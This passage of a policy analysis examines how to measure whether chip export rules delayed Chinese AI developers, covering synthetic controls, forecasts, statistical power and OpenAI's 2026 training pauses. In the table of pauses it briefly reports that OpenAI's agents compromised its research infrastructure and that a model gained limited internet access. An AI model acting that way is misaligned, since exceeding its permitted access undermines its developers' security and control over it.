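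Better chips seem to have helped, but the result is fragile. If Zhipu's period starts with GLM-5 in February instead of GLM-5.1 in April, its gain rises to 1.4 points a month, close to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's April model already had Blackwell traces, so its row doesn't compare DeepSeek before and after it had the chips.

A proper study would need data on how many chips each developer had and when it got them. It would also have to account for two biases. Strong developers may find it easier to get good chips, which would make the chips look more useful than they are. Chinese developers also publish many of their models, so a company without Blackwells can learn from one that has them, which would hide part of the chips' effect.

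The new rule might allow a fairer comparison because it should hurt companies that rent chips abroad more than companies that own chips in China. Researchers would first need to know which companies rent, and how much.

### Building a stand-in for China

A synthetic control is a weighted mix of developers that the act did not affect. The analyst chooses weights that add up to one, so that the mix's scores before the act match the rival's as closely as possible. If the rival scores below the mix after the act, the difference is the estimated effect.

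In late April 2026, for example, the best Chinese model scored 151.0, OpenAI's best scored 161.7 and the best from the French company Mistral scored 142.5. A mix of 44 percent OpenAI and 56 percent Mistral also gives 151.0. The same mix gives 140.5 for early May 2025, when the best Chinese model scored 139.7. The match is surprisingly close, but two dates are far too few to rely on.

There are also too few developers to build the mix from. Only six outside China have scores for models from both 2025 and 2026 on Epoch AI's index: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral. To test whether a result could be luck, analysts usually pretend that the act hit each unaffected developer in turn and measure the resulting gap. With six developers and China, China's gap would have a one-in-seven chance of being the largest even if the act had no effect. Reaching the usual 5 percent standard would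 take at least 19 unaffected developers.

Five of the six are American and may have received chips that Nvidia couldn't sell to China, so they aren't really unaffected. The method is even weaker for the 2023 controls because Epoch AI's first Chinese scores date from June 2023, only five months before those rules took effect.

### Forecasts and internal records

A forecast published before an action gives a counterfactual that nobody can adjust afterwards. For example, scaling01's July 2026 projection implies that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview between January and March 2027. If the match comes in June, that alone won't show that the November rule caused a delay of three months or more, because a forecast can miss by that much for many other reasons.

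Several forecasters could instead give two dates for the same milestone, one assuming that the rule takes effect and one assuming that it doesn't. The difference would be the delay they expect the rule to cause. Only one of the two dates can be checked against what happens, so readers would have to judge the other by the forecasters' record on similar questions.

Epoch AI publishes weekly forecasts for the frontier up to January 2027. For 19 November 2026, it expected a record-setting model to score 168.3, with a 90 percent range of 164.7 to 174.4, or about eight months of progress. A model would have to be about three months behind the trend to score below that range.

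A developer's internal records could be more precise. They might include dated plans, daily chip use, failed runs and the reasons for each postponement. Chinese developers have little reason to publish these, but court cases, company filings and former employees sometimes reveal parts of them.

### How small a delay could anyone detect?

Scores for individual models are too imprecise to reveal a delay of a few months. Epoch AI originally gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a 90 percent interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which spans about six months of progress at 14 points a year. In the September 2026 edition, they narrowed it to 151.3 to 155.1, or about three months of progress. But the interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max still runs from 140.5 to 157.8, or almost 15 months of progress.

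Averaging many readings helps. As an illustration not taken from any published study, suppose single readings of the Chinese lag have a standard deviation of three months, and an analyst has eight readings from before a rule and eight from after it.

1. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 3 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or 1.5 months.
2. Suppose the analyst accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. The effect must then be at least 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors.
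3. The smallest delay the analyst can reliably detect is therefore 2.8 × 1.5, or about 4.2 months.

A three-month delay would show up only about half the time, and probably less often in practice, because one strong American model can lengthen the lag for several readings in a row. The 16 readings therefore contain less information than 16 independent ones would. The table shows the size of this effect.

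| Standard deviation of readings | Readings before and after | Correlation between neighbouring readings | Smallest delay reliably detected | Chance of detecting a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 and 8 | None | 4.2 months | 52% |
| 3 months | 8 and 8 | 0.5 | 6.3 months | 27% |
| 3 months | 16 and 16 | None | 3.0 months | 81% |
| 1.6 months | 8 and 8 | None | 2.2 months | 96% |
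| 1.6 months | 8 and 8 | 0.5 | 3.4 months | 70% |

The lags of seven leading Chinese models released between January and July 2026 have a standard deviation of 1.6 months, so three months may be too pessimistic for a quiet period. Over the longer period Epoch AI covered, the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

So a study that finds no effect hasn't ruled out that a rule caused a delay, and one that finds a delay may exaggerate it. In the three-month case with independent readings, an estimate is statistically significant only if it is above about 2.9 months. If the true delay was one month, the estimate would usually fall below that threshold, and the rare significant estimate would be about three times too long.

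### OpenAI's pauses as a test

OpenAI interrupted its own training twice in 2026 and has since made the periods public. These pauses show what a known interruption looks like from outside, although nobody imposed them to help a rival. They mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI shut down a service used for training after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused RL on its latest models for two weeks |
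| 7 August | It moved Astra, its next flagship model, to more secure research environments |
| 28 August | It restarted a large RL run that it had held back |
| 3 September | It released GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | It paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access |
| 1 October | It resumed training |
| 17 November | It released GPT-6.2 Astra |

#### What OpenAI's own records show

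OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a sharp fall in computing power for RL after 20 July. In the week after 7 August, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent, but other models received 17.2 percent more, which made up for about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that total RL computing power fell by only about 2 percent.

Astra lost inputs, but OpenAI as a whole lost very little that week because its researchers found other uses for the chips. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that it also had more computing power than in 2025. An analyst who saw only the experiment figure would think research had sped up.

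OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outsiders can't measure the delay to the release because OpenAI hasn't said when it would otherwise have released Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the release date was already unclear.

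#### Does any index show the pauses?

Epoch AI's index doesn't show that a delay changed a rival's path, and a pause of a few weeks would be almost impossible to see in it. At 14 points a year, two weeks amount to about half a point, and even the 39 days between 20 July and 28 August amount to only 1.5 points. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for a record-setting model on 3 September was almost nine points wide.

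No model beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 on the index between 9 June and the end of August, by which time the record was about two months behind the trend line. This flat stretch is not evidence that the pause had an effect, because the record had already stood for 41 days when OpenAI's first pause began, and an Anthropic model had set it.

Release dates are also weak evidence that a delay changed a rival's path. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, OpenAI released a new numbered version every 56 days on average, with gaps of between 28 and 98 days. The next gap was also 56 days, even though it included the first pause. It ended on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

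That comparison depends on which models an analyst counts. GPT-5.6 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index. If the analyst leaves out GPT-5.6 for that reason, the gap before Astra becomes 133 days, which looks like a long delay even though 88 of those days had passed before the pause began.

The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI released three smaller models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, according to its list of releases. The 26 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were the shortest gap since GPT-5, presumably because OpenAI had trained the new model before the pause. OpenAI didn't reveal the restart until 23 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

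There is no clear sign that OpenAI lost its place either. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports OpenAI's own results, which put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead on a test of professional work. The test can't show whether OpenAI would have been further ahead without the pauses.

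#### A better version of the test

OpenAI could publish the milestone dates it had planned before 20 July, next to the dates it achieved. Outsiders could then compare them to look for a delay, which can differ in length from the pause that caused it. A two-week stop may delay a milestone by less than two weeks if researchers do useful work in the meantime, or by more if restarting is slow. OpenAI's new monitoring could also add to the delay, because it uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference (running models rather than updating them) that it covers.

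Waiting for more pauses wouldn't help much, because the gaps between OpenAI's releases vary so widely that detecting an average delay of two weeks would take about 30 pauses.

Researchers could test a method for detecting delays by adding artificial ones to old data. They would shift every Chinese release after a chosen date to one, three or six months later, then ask other analysts to find the change without telling them the date or the length of the delay. A method that can't detect a three-month delay in this test shouldn't be used to claim one in real data.

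### Checking a claim that an act "bought" months

1. **What do the months measure?** A longer lag, a longer catch-up time and a shortage of compute are all different from a delay. The claim should also name the level of ability that arrived late.
2. **What is the counterfactual?** A forecast or plan from before the act is stronger evidence than one that somebody reconstructed later.
3. **How much did the rival lose after replacing what it could?** A count of blocked chips is not enough.
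4. **Which project was late?** The claim should allow for the developer's usual slippage and for work it moved elsewhere.
5. **What else happened at the time?** Likely alternatives include a leap by the leader, a change in Chinese policy or an ordinary gap between releases.
6. **Could the data have revealed a delay this small?** The claim needs an error range. If the range includes zero, the act may have bought nothing.
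7. **Does the result survive other reasonable choices?** Changing the tests moved CAISI's reading of DeepSeek V4 Pro from about eight months to about two. Analysts should choose their tests, dates and models in advance.
8. **Did the delay last until it was useful?** Three months in 2026 may have shrunk to a few weeks by 2028.
9. **Who used the time, and what would they have done without it?** If the leader didn't slow down, finish a test or get better terms, the delay may not have changed anything.
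10. **Does the person making the claim benefit from it?** Officials want their policies to look effective, and companies may want restrictions on their competitors.

For many claims, there will be good answers to the third and fourth questions but poor answers to the rest. In that case it is fair to say that the act deprived the rival of chips and delayed a project, but not that it gained a particular number of months.
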